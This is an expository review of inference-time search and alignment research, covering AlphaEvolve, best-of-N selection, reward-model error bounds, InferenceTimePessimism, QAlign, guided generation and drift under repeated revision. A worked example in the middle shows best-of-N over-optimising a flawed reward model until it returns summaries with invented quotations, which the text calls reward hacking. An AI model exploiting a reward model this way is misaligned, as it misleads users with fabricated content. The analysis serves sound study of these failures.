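According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve started from a minimal code skeleton and made the changes behind its matrix results over 15 mutations, or successive rounds of edits. Suppose each edit had a 1 in 100 chance, given the program before it. The probability of making all 15 in a row without feedback would be 10⁻³⁰. If the evaluator recognises each improvement and the database keeps it, the search would need about 1,500 attempts on average.

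The arithmetic is the same as in the 20-step proof, with whole programs in place of proof steps. The search also needs something like a good step-level check. If an edit is useful only when combined with a later one, the evaluator gives it no credit, and the search may abandon it.

The invented numbers probably make the whole program look less likely than it was, because a model could reach an equally good program by other routes. Checking this would require sampling complete programs from the same models without feedback, and the published accounts don't include such a test for the matrix result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared sampling with and without feedback on other mathematical problems, using gpt-oss-120b, a post-trained open model. They drew 25,600 independent samples on each problem and gave OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, the same number of samples.

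One of the problems, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no single difference between members of the two groups occurs too often. The other two concern how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. In all three, a solution is a function that proves a bound, and anyone can check the bound by calculating it directly.

| Method | Erdős problem (lower is better) | First overlap inequality (lower is better) | Second overlap inequality (higher is better) |
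|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, first version | 0.380924 | 1.50530 | 0.8962 |
| gpt-oss-120b, independent samples | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |

On the Erdős problem, independent samples from gpt-oss-120b beat AlphaEvolve's published record within 25,600 samples, so the model could already produce a result that good without evolutionary search. This doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's Gemini models, which were different and older, could have done the same.

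On the other two problems, reusing earlier attempts produced better results than the same number of fresh starts. The true advantage may be larger, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many responses ran out of space. None of the 25,600 independent samples matched OpenEvolve's results there. But by the 3/n rule, such a solution could still turn up as often as once in 8,500 samples, so we can't say that independent sampling would never produce one. The search made such a solution easier to find, but we can't tell from the data how much easier.

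Probabilities of text also leave out the ordinary computation that supplied some of the results in these searches. In the matrix case, the language models improved a numerical search program, and running that program found the method with 48 multiplications. The independent samples from gpt-oss-120b also consisted of code, which could run for up to ten minutes. A program that a model writes fairly often can therefore produce a method that no model would ever write down directly.

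No one could have put the 48-multiplication method into the prompt, because no one knew it. People did supply the evaluator, which defines what counts as progress in the search, and they sometimes gave further guidance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that in later AlphaEvolve work on the first overlap inequality, the mathematicians suggested techniques for the programs to use. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

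The final instructions may be short, but that doesn't show how much work went into finding them. Davis complained in June 2025 that DeepMind had not published the amount of human time, number of attempts or amount of computation its results took. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how often the same system fails when its users choose less well.

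## When good responses are rare and the reward model is unreliable

AlphaEvolve's evaluator could score a program correctly even if nobody had written anything like it. Reward models are less dependable because they learn from examples, most of which are ordinary responses.

Suppose a company trains a reward model on 100,000 responses from the base model, and only one response in a million is excellent. There is a 90% chance that the training data contains no excellent responses. A user who draws a thousand samples will almost certainly not get one either. Several million samples will probably include a few, but the reward model then has to score a kind of text that was probably missing from its training data. A search for responses far from the base model's usual output therefore tends to have too few good candidates and no reliable way to identify them.

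A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on average and still be useless for the rare responses that a large search is meant to find. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over responses from the base model. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a reward model that is completely wrong about a one-in-a-million response adds only 0.000001 to ε².

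### Why more samples can make the answer worse

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a court case, and the reward model gives high scores to summaries with vivid quotations. The base model writes three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Share of responses | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| With invented quotations | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

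The reward model is right about 99.9% of the summaries, and ε² is only 0.001. But best-of-N returns invented quotations whenever they appear in any of the N samples:

| Samples | Average score | Average true quality | Invented quotations returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 63% |
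| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | over 99.9% |

As the number of samples grows, the reward model's score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at about 35 samples and then falls to zero. This is reward hacking. The base model invents quotations no more often in the last row than in the first, but a search over more samples has more chances to find them.

Small random errors have a similar effect. A response's score is its true quality plus an error, so the highest-scoring response tends to have a large positive error. When many good candidates are of similar quality, which one scores highest depends largely on the errors.

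A user who sees only the scores can't tell when more samples start to do harm. Huang and colleagues note that finding this point may be impossible in practice, especially for each prompt separately.

### A loss that no method can avoid

A better selection rule would help with the court summaries, but there is a limit to what any rule can guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove this for every method that sees only sampled responses, their probabilities and their scores. Take any such method and any value of C from 16 up to the largest that the base model allows. Then there is some true reward, some reward model with error ε² and some better policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C for which the method's average true reward falls short of the better policy's by at least

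¼ × √(C × ε²)

With ε² = 0.01 and C = 16, the loss is ¼ × √0.16, or 0.1. With the same reward model error and C = 400, it is ¼ × √4, or 0.5, which is half the range if rewards run from 0 to 1. The number of samples does not appear in the formula, so drawing more can't remove the loss.

A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the base model writes 16 kinds of response equally often, and the reward model scores them all 0.5. The true reward is 0.5 for 15 kinds and 0.9 for the other. The squared error is 0.16 for one response in 16 and zero for the rest, so ε² is 0.01. A policy that writes only the best kind has a coverage coefficient of 16. Because the scores are identical, the search can't use them to identify the best kind. Any search rule returns at least one kind no more than one time in 16, and if that kind is the best, the search loses at least 15/16 × 0.4, or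 0.375, on average.

More generally, if a reward model's average squared error is at most ε², its error on a kind of response that makes up 1/C of the output can still be as large as √(C × ε²), which grows as that kind of response becomes rarer.

The bound is a worst-case result. It shows that such a reward function exists, but the loss on a real task may be much smaller. For example, a reward model that scores every response exactly 0.1 too high also has ε² = 0.01, but it ranks the responses perfectly, so its errors don't affect which response best-of-N picks. A developer therefore can't use C and ε² alone to predict how much a particular search will lose.

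### Capping the amplification

Best-of-N can do worse than this limit requires. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues show that it falls short of the better policy by at most

C/N + √(N × ε²)

As the number of samples grows, the first term shrinks because a good response is more likely to be among them, and the second grows because the search finds more of the reward model's mistakes. For a fixed C, the best number of samples leaves a shortfall on the order of ε^(2/3), while the lower limit for any method is on the order of ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N has a shortfall this large.

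The trouble is that N controls both how widely the method searches and how far it trusts the reward model. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, separates these with a second setting, β:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these responses is 1.
3. Give each response the weight w = max(0, (score − λ)/β).
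4. Go through another N responses in turn, accept each with probability w/M, where M is the largest weight possible, and return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one extra sample.

The method aims for a policy that multiplies each response's probability under the base model by a weight w. For rewards between 0 and 1, w is at most 1/β + 1, however many samples the user draws.

With β = 0.02, the cutoff for the court summaries is about 0.60. Ordinary summaries get a weight of zero, good ones 9.8 and those with invented quotations 19.8. The method returns a good summary 98% of the time and one with invented quotations 2% of the time. The average true quality is 0.78, which is slightly above the highest that best-of-N can reach and does not change as N grows.

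The weights rise linearly with the score, whereas the tilted distribution's weights rise exponentially. In this example, the tilted distribution does not get above about 0.68 for any β. A β small enough to remove most ordinary summaries also makes invented quotations far too common.

InferenceTimePessimism takes its name from reinforcement learning, where "pessimism" means treating an uncertain option as worse than its estimate. The method maximises the average score minus a penalty of β × (C′ − 1)/2, where C′ is the new policy's coverage coefficient. Penalising C′ makes sense because the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses can be as large as √(C′ × ε²). Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, the method matches the limit for all methods up to a constant factor.

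Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K. For each problem, they generated about 20,000 responses and drew random subsets to simulate different values of N. With OASST, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N became more accurate and then less accurate as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from a single response when both methods had 8,192 samples. Phi-3-Mini is a post-trained model. Huang and colleagues identify the other model only as Mistral-7B, which exists in pretrained-only and post-trained versions.

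| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM (8B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing from 8,192 samples gave worse answers than taking one sample. Pessimism prevented this, but it reduced Mistral-7B's improvement by about ten points when the strongest reward model was used.

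The comparison is somewhat biased towards pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each setting but kept N at 8,192. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N performed about as well as pessimism. Their theory predicts this, since it implies that best-of-N is nearly optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. The practical advantage of pessimism is that it protects a user who doesn't know the right N, though that user still has to choose β.

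### What the cap gives up

Now suppose that the summaries with a score of 1 contain real quotations that nobody else had found, and their true quality is also 1. Best-of-10,000 would return one almost every time, for an average quality of 1.00. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.02 would still return one only 2% of the time, for an average quality of 0.80.

The scores and probabilities are the same in both versions of the example, so no rule based on those alone can limit the response when its quotations are invented and favour it when they are real. Methods of this kind prevent reward hacking by limiting how common any rare response can become, including rare responses whose scores are accurate. Mistral-7B's results with ARMO-RM suggest that this drawback can be substantial when the reward model is good.

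Avoiding the trade-off requires more information about the responses, which in this case somebody could get by looking up the quotations. For the Lean lemma, the proof checker is perfect, so there is no reason to limit amplification. With a cap of 20, at most 20 in a million returned responses would be valid proofs.

### Average quality and win rate

Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N leads to reward hacking when N is too large. But their proof that a well-chosen N makes it optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. Both results hold, because they rest on different assumptions:

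| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against a fresh response from the base model |
| Reward model error | Average squared difference from the true reward | How often the reward model misorders two of the base model's responses |

The choice between maximising average reward and maximising win rate matters most when good responses are rare. Suppose a chemist asks for a catalyst, and one suggestion in a million is worth a thousand times as much as the others. A method that misses it gets a much lower average reward than one that finds it. Missing it hardly affects the win rate, because a suggestion that is only slightly better than the usual ones also counts as a win. Sriraman and Block point out that the hard cases in the earlier theory depend on rare responses with high rewards, which have little effect on the win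 rate.

Sriraman and Block also have a good argument for their measure of error. If a developer doubles every score, best-of-N still picks the same response, but the squared error can change a lot. And most reward models learn from pairs of responses, so there may be no true numerical reward to compare their scores with.

Their guarantee still weakens as N grows. If the reward model misorders a fraction e of pairs, its errors add at most about N × e to the shortfall, ignoring constants and logarithms. With one pair in a thousand misordered, this bound is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 1,000 samples, and a bound of 1 guarantees nothing. The guarantee also weakens if the opponent is a much stronger model. If that model writes some responses L times as often as the base model does, the bound grows by a factor of L.

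To remove the reward hacking, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N responses and picking one at random from the top 1/M by score. For the court summaries with M = 20, this means choosing from the top 5%, which again gives a good summary about 98% of the time. The guarantee does not get worse as N grows, and the method is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism. They also construct cases in which it has a far better win rate. But the user has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the more common method where users can tune N.

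Win rate is a reasonable goal for everyday chat, and the result helps explain why such a simple method works well. The result is much less informative about whether search can find a rare and exceptional response, because finding one barely raises the win rate.

### Sampling many answers and voting

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, avoid picking the highest score altogether. Their method, QAlign, draws a long series of responses that approximates the tilted distribution, then returns the most common answer. Like Karan and Du's power sampler, it repeatedly rewrites its current response from a random position onwards. It accepts the new version with a probability equal to the smaller of 1 and

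exp((new score − old score)/β) × (old length/new length)

For example, if β = 1 and the new version is equally long but scores one point lower, QAlign accepts it 37% of the time. The base model's probabilities cancel out of the formula, so the method can work with a model available only through an online service, as long as the service lets the user continue a partial response.

The final vote only works for questions with definite answers. For open-ended requests, QAlign returns the response whose wording overlaps most with the others.

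The table shows results in per cent, with 1,024 responses per question. The base model is Tülu 3 8B SFT, which was post-trained on example answers but not on preferences. MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. In weighted voting, responses with higher scores count for more.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | Preference-trained model, majority vote |
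|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

QAlign scored 13.6 points above best-of-N on average. But majority voting, which doesn't use the reward model, scored 8.8 points above best-of-N, so the other 4.8 points are a better measure of what QAlign gained from the reward model. The comparison also puts best-of-N at a disadvantage, because its accuracy had peaked at a smaller budget. In a separate GSM8K test with the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model built for the task, best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a while before it got worse.

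QAlign did about as well as preference training. The preference-trained model scored slightly higher on three of the five benchmarks, while QAlign led by larger margins on the other two, MATH500 and TruthfulQA.

More computation brings QAlign closer to the tilted distribution, but if the reward model's scores are wrong, that distribution is the wrong target. Voting corrects some of these errors, because a strange response with an inflated score rarely shares its answer with many others. But voting also rejects a correct answer that appears in 10% of the responses if a wrong one appears in 30%. QAlign's protection against rare errors can therefore also exclude rare correct answers, a drawback similar to InferenceTimePessimism's.

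### Learning which responses are good

All of these methods start with a finished reward model. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* studies when a learner can succeed with only labelled examples. For each training prompt, the learner sees k responses from the base model, each labelled good or bad. It then gets a new prompt with k new responses and has to pick a good one. The theory assumes the base model writes a good response with probability at least γ on practically every prompt.

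Whether this is possible depends on which reward functions the learner has to consider. The paper defines the "alignment dimension" of this set of functions as the largest number of cases, each made up of a prompt and two responses, such that for every way of picking a winner in each case, some function in the set rates all the winners good and all the losers bad. The learner then can't infer the winner in one of these cases from the winners in the others. The paper proves that learning is possible exactly when the alignment dimension is finite.

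Picking a good response can be much easier than learning which responses are good. Suppose every prompt has two answers. The first is always good, and the second is good or bad with no pattern. No amount of data will let a learner predict whether the second answer to a new prompt is good, but the learner can succeed by choosing the first whenever it is available. A reward model fitted to the data might wrongly approve the second answer, and best-of-N could then return it.

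In another example, the answers to each prompt run from cautious to bold, and every answer beyond some point is bad. That point differs for every prompt, so a reward model that labels answers as good or bad will often misplace it on a new prompt. But if any candidate is good, the most cautious one is. The paper proves that fitting a good-or-bad reward model and then picking the answer it rates highest fails here, but does not settle whether a numerical score would work. A pessimistic rule, which accepts only answers that every remaining reward function labels good, succeeds in this example. It fails in a third example, where the remaining functions never all label the same answer good, so the rule accepts nothing.

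The method that works in general learns to compare two responses, then compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose B of the candidates are bad and the method correctly judges every comparison between a good candidate and a bad one. Each good candidate then wins at least B comparisons, while a bad one can beat only other bad ones and so wins at most B − 1.

This takes far more computation and training data when good responses are rare. For a 5% failure rate, the guarantee needs 37 candidates if γ is 0.1, but about 3.7 million if γ is one in a million. Comparing every pair would then take almost seven trillion comparisons. The required number of training prompts grows with the square of the number of candidates, so it would be about ten billion times as large as when γ is 0.1. These numbers are sufficient for the proof, but a real task may need far fewer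 candidates, comparisons and prompts.

The theory also assumes that the labels are always right and that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. In practice, users often ask about things the training prompts didn't cover.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Faria and Smith tested a mild change in prompts by training a reward model on GSM8K problems and then using it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of similar problems with different numbers and sometimes with irrelevant clauses added. Every method became less accurate, but best-of-N and weighted voting lost more accuracy than majority voting, which uses no reward model. Faria and Smith suspect that the reward model had learned patterns specific to GSM8K.

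With enough computation, QAlign caught up with majority voting on GSM-Symbolic. The QAlign paper presents this as evidence that the method is robust to an unreliable reward model. That seems right, but it also means the reward model brought little or no benefit over voting on the new problems, even though these were still grade-school maths.

A model that guides another model step by step can also be poor at the task. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, studied models fine-tuned for mathematics, programming or medicine. Such fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so a developer might use a general-purpose model to guide the specialised one. They tested a method similar to NUDGING that mixes the two models' next-token probabilities. The table shows the GSM8K results, in percentages, when four general models guided Mathstral-7B, which is fine-tuned for mathematics.

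| Guidance model | Responses that continued past an end marker | Correct answer present but not final | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 11.5 | 79.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 | 16.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4 | 16.7 | 75.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.7 | 16.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 61.3 | 27.7 |

With Qwen3-8B as the guide, accuracy fell by 51 points, mostly because Mathstral did not stop writing when it should have. It would reach the right answer, but the guidance made it continue, and the scoring program then took a later number as the answer. The correct answer appeared in 84.8% of the responses that counted as wrong. A person might have found many of them usable, though untidy.

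Gan and colleagues blame the guide's lack of specialised knowledge, which they say includes knowing when a specialised task is finished. The table only partly supports this. The other three guides each lowered the score by about three points, even though two of them made the text run on just as often. Qwen3-8B is also an odd example of a model without mathematical knowledge, since Theodoropoulos and colleagues found that it scored 83.9% on MATH500 with ordinary sampling. The results show more clearly that a developer can't use the rate of missed endings to predict how much harm a guide will do.

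They also identify a safety problem with methods such as NUDGING, in which a guide model steps in only when the base model is uncertain about the next token. A specialised model may be very confident while writing something harmful in its own field, such as working malware, so the guide never steps in.

Their alternative, CREST, has the base model write a short trial response and checks its hidden states for signs of danger. If necessary, CREST shifts the hidden states in a direction associated with safe answers, which it takes from the guidance model. It makes these shifts only during the first part of the response, so the specialised model still controls when the response ends. Gan and colleagues report that CREST beat earlier methods by up to 22.2% on safety benchmarks while preserving the models' specialised abilities.

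## How repeated refinement changes text

Best-of-N and guided generation change a model's output by favouring some of its text over the rest. Repeated revision can change the output without selection, because each version becomes part of the next prompt.

Suppose a model writes a formal cover letter 10% of the time and a plain one otherwise. A user hands each letter back and asks for a better version. A revision turns a plain letter formal with probability 0.6 and a formal letter plain with probability 0.1. After one round, the share of formal letters is

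0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

The figure is 79% after two rounds and 84% after three, and it levels off at about 86%, even though nobody has scored or rejected any letters.

### Revision as a Markov chain

If the model sees only the latest version and the same instructions each time, the process is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one. Let a be the probability that a revision turns plain text formal, and b the probability of the reverse. The formal share after t rounds is

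F + (1 − a − b)^t × (starting share − F), where F = a/(a + b)

In the example, F is 0.6/0.7, or 86%, and each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to it, so the starting share soon has little effect. If only one first draft in a million were formal, 60% of the letters would be formal after one revision and 78% after two. Best-of-1,000 could raise the same one-in-a-million share to at most 0.1%.

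As with the museum's catalogue entries, the prompt affects how often the behaviour appears: this model rarely writes formally under one prompt, but does so 60% of the time when it revises a plain letter.

A few rounds of refinement may not reveal the long-run result. If each round has a 1% chance of making a plain letter formal and a 0.1% chance of making a formal letter plain, a set of letters that starts all plain is still under 10% formal after ten rounds, but its formal share eventually approaches 91%.

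*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to correct and incorrect solutions. If a model repairs a larger share of its wrong solutions each round than it spoils of its right ones, most of its solutions eventually end up correct, however poor the first attempts were. If it spoils a larger share than it repairs, most end up wrong. For example, a model that starts at 70% accuracy and each round repairs 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 20% of its right ones falls to 59% after one round and eventually to 33%.

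Revision can improve a model's text or make it worse. *FinLFQA* (2025), which tested long answers to financial questions, found that revision based only on a model's own feedback made the answers worse for every model tested. Feedback from the larger Llama-3.3-70B helped Llama-3.2-3B but not Llama-3.2-1B, so even outside feedback may help only if the model is able to use it.

Liu and colleagues got better results with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model distilled from a much larger one. A majority vote over 128 separate attempts had failed to solve nine of 60 AIME competition problems. When they had the model repeatedly check and correct its own solutions in several parallel chains, a vote among the chains solved five of the nine. One of the five took 80 rounds, and none of the 128 separate attempts at it had been correct.

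Finding no correct solutions in 128 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. The 80 rounds of refinement used about 10 million tokens, enough for at least 150 more separate attempts, which might also have included a correct solution. The advantage of refinement here may be that it made the correct answer common enough to win a vote, which extra samples from the original prompt would not do.

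The two-state model treats all wrong solutions alike, but a solution with one small error is easier to repair than one built on a wrong idea, so the repair rate can fall once the easy cases are fixed. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same kind of curve for accuracy averaged over many questions, but an average can hide questions on which the model never improves.

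### When the text stops changing

Refinement can also settle on particular wording. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so in principle the same draft always leads to the same revision. There are finitely many texts below a given length, so if the drafts stay below that length, one must eventually recur, and the revisions then repeat in a loop. If the loop contains a single text, that text is a fixed point. Sampling at a temperature above 0 can leave a loop, but it may return so often that researchers still call the loop an attractor.

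This argument doesn't show how long the text takes to settle. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this by having GPT-5.5, a post-trained model, revise each of 50 abstracts from the machine learning conference ICML 2025 ten times. They instructed the model to improve the writing and preserve all claims and numbers. They defined the size of an edit as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version.

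| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds before this happened | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Average edit in the tenth round | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| Abstracts that came back unchanged in the tenth round | 56% | 92% |

Most of the editing happened early. At temperature 0, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average. Fifteen abstracts from 2020 also settled quickly, so the result doesn't depend on recent abstracts that a language model may already have polished.

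In the study, an abstract counts as having reached an exact fixed point the first time it comes back unchanged, which gives the figures of 94% and 100%. The last row shows that many of these abstracts later changed again. At the default temperature, a text can come back unchanged by chance. At temperature 0, a true fixed point would never change, so the 8% that still changed in the tenth round suggest the service was not fully deterministic.

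At the default temperature, the average edit size closely follows the curve

0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

where t is 0 for the first revision. The part above 0.007 shrinks by about 60% each round, much like the distance to 86% in the cover letter example. The fit is very good, with an R² of 0.990 (1 would be perfect). But the curve has three adjustable numbers and only ten averages to match, so many processes that slow down and level off would fit about as well.

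The prompt may explain part of the result. It included instructions to leave a sentence unchanged if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. A model that follows these instructions will tend to stop making changes, and the experiment didn't include a prompt without them.

Text can stop changing without having improved, so the researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 runs. It chose the tenth revision as the best every time and rated all three versions equally faithful to the technical content. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average score for conciseness rose from 3.9 for the original to 4.2 for the first revision and 5.0 for the tenth. The score for scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 and then 5.0.

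These scores are weak evidence because they come from only ten abstracts and one model judge, and no human expert checked whether the revisions preserved the meaning. Both scores also rose more after the first revision than during it, which is odd because each later revision changed much less text on average. The judge's scores may reflect something other than the quality of the writing.

If the improvement is real, this is the useful kind of convergence, and a user can stop after two or three rounds. *GIER* (2025) found a similar pattern on SciFact, a test in which a model must find evidence for or against a scientific claim. The share of the relevant evidence that the model found rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds of refinement, then barely changed and finally fell. Even in the rounds that helped, a growing share of the sentences it picked were irrelevant.

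### Cycles and the loss of variety

Unlike a request to improve a text, a request to paraphrase it cannot be met by leaving the text unchanged. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight post-trained models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The models tended to alternate between two groups of similar versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier.

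The measure of this alternation is 1 minus the average edit size between versions two rounds apart. It was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score highly, but a comparison of all 15 versions clearly shows that versions from odd rounds resemble each other, as do those from even rounds.

According to Wang and colleagues, the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and once the text consists of wording to which the model assigns high probability, returning to the previous version is an easy way to change it. When they also required each version to differ from the version two steps earlier, the models produced three-step cycles, which supports this explanation. Cycles also appeared when models repeatedly polished a text, clarified it, or translated it into another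 language and back.

They then tried to break the cycle in paragraphs rewritten by GPT-4o-mini and other models. Some of the results were:

| Change to the procedure | Similarity two rounds apart, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that demands more varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions and deletions in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
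| Swapping words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Alternating between four prompts or four models did not remove the cycle. Higher temperatures made the versions less alike, but the cycle remained until the text turned into nonsense.

The standard procedure in this study also encouraged repetition. In each round, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and kept the most likely one, which is a form of sharpening. They recommend picking one of the ten at random instead, which weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Keeping an unlikely candidate also weakened the cycle but changed the meaning more.

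Repeated rephrasing produces much more varied text when a model samples its tokens than when it always picks the most likely one. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) ran 50 rounds of rephrasing with four post-trained models. When the models always picked the most likely token, the text soon entered a short loop. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word, though individual sentences often did.

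Lost variety does little harm to someone who wants one clear abstract, but it can ruin a search that depends on new ideas. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied this in *Mutation Without Variation*, using chains of 300 program edits. At each step, a model had to change the program it was given. The researchers accepted every valid edit, whether or not it improved the program, so that any loss of variety would come from the edits themselves.

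The programs were written in a small language designed for controlling an agent on a grid. For example, a program might make the agent turn left at a wall and otherwise move forward. Changing "left" to "right" gives a new program with the same structure, while adding a loop gives a new structure. Gurkan and colleagues counted both new programs and new structures.

They ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures in 300 steps, so more than 93% of the edits in those chains produced a structure that had already appeared. For comparison, they ran a classical mutation method that replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one. Its chains averaged about 270 different programs and 143 different structures.

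The wording of the prompt made an enormous difference. Gurkan and colleagues picked four of the 50 prompts, including the most and least varied, and repeated each one 30 times:

| Instruction | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
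| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical mutation | about 270 | 143 |

Three of these instructions ask for small changes, so, unsurprisingly, the structure mostly survived. The classical method had no such restriction, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model. With the "exploratory" prompt, the model matched the classical method. The loss of variety is therefore common but avoidable. However, Gurkan and colleagues found it hard to predict which prompts would avoid it, because similar wordings could give very different results.

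The variety of programs also depended on the model. With one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only six programs and a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on reached up to 301 programs and 225 structures. Reasoning increased variety in both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it, but they ran each combination of model and prompt only once. They also measured only the form of the programs, and a random edit can easily produce a new structure that does nothing useful.

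Evolutionary search systems preserve variety in several ways. AlphaEvolve, for example, stores programs in a database so the search can return to an older one, whereas a plain chain keeps only its latest version. Other systems reject programs too similar to earlier ones, or maintain separate groups that evolve in different directions. Gurkan and colleagues mention several such systems but did not test whether these measures overcome the repetition.

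An archive can preserve variety that the model has already produced, but new structures have to come from new edits. If 93% of edits repeat a known structure, a filter that rejects repeats needs about 14 edits to find one new structure. That number will rise as the model runs out of structures it can easily produce.

### Drift from the original

A chain can lose what the user wanted even while it keeps producing new text. In the cover letter example, suppose 10% of the letters in one group are formal at the start, and 90% in another. The gap between the groups shrinks from 80 percentage points to 24 after one revision and about 7 after two, so it gets harder to tell from a letter's style which group it came from.

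Geng and colleagues prove that if two sets of texts go through the same revision process, the KL divergence between them can't increase. If each revision uses only the latest version, the process can therefore lose information about the original but can't recover it. Including the original request or draft in every prompt avoids this problem, since the model can then compare each version with the original.

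Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how texts change over 50 rounds. They gave six post-trained models 20 human-written texts and asked them to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

To find where a property was heading, they fitted a straight line:

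value at the end of the chain = I + s × value at the start

If the same line applied to each further chain, the value would settle at I/(1 − s). The strength of the attraction is defined as 1 − |s|, which is 1 if the starting text makes no difference to the result. A single revision of the cover letters fits a line with I = 0.6 and s = 0.3, so the value would settle at 86%, and the strength is 0.7.

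Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. This is good if the aim is polite text, but a rephrased witness statement should still contain the threats the witness reported. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. Drift was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a prompt that leaves less freedom helps to limit drift.

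A model's first response could be a poor guide to its output later in a long chain. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after one round, but after nine rounds Llama-3-8B's was much less toxic.

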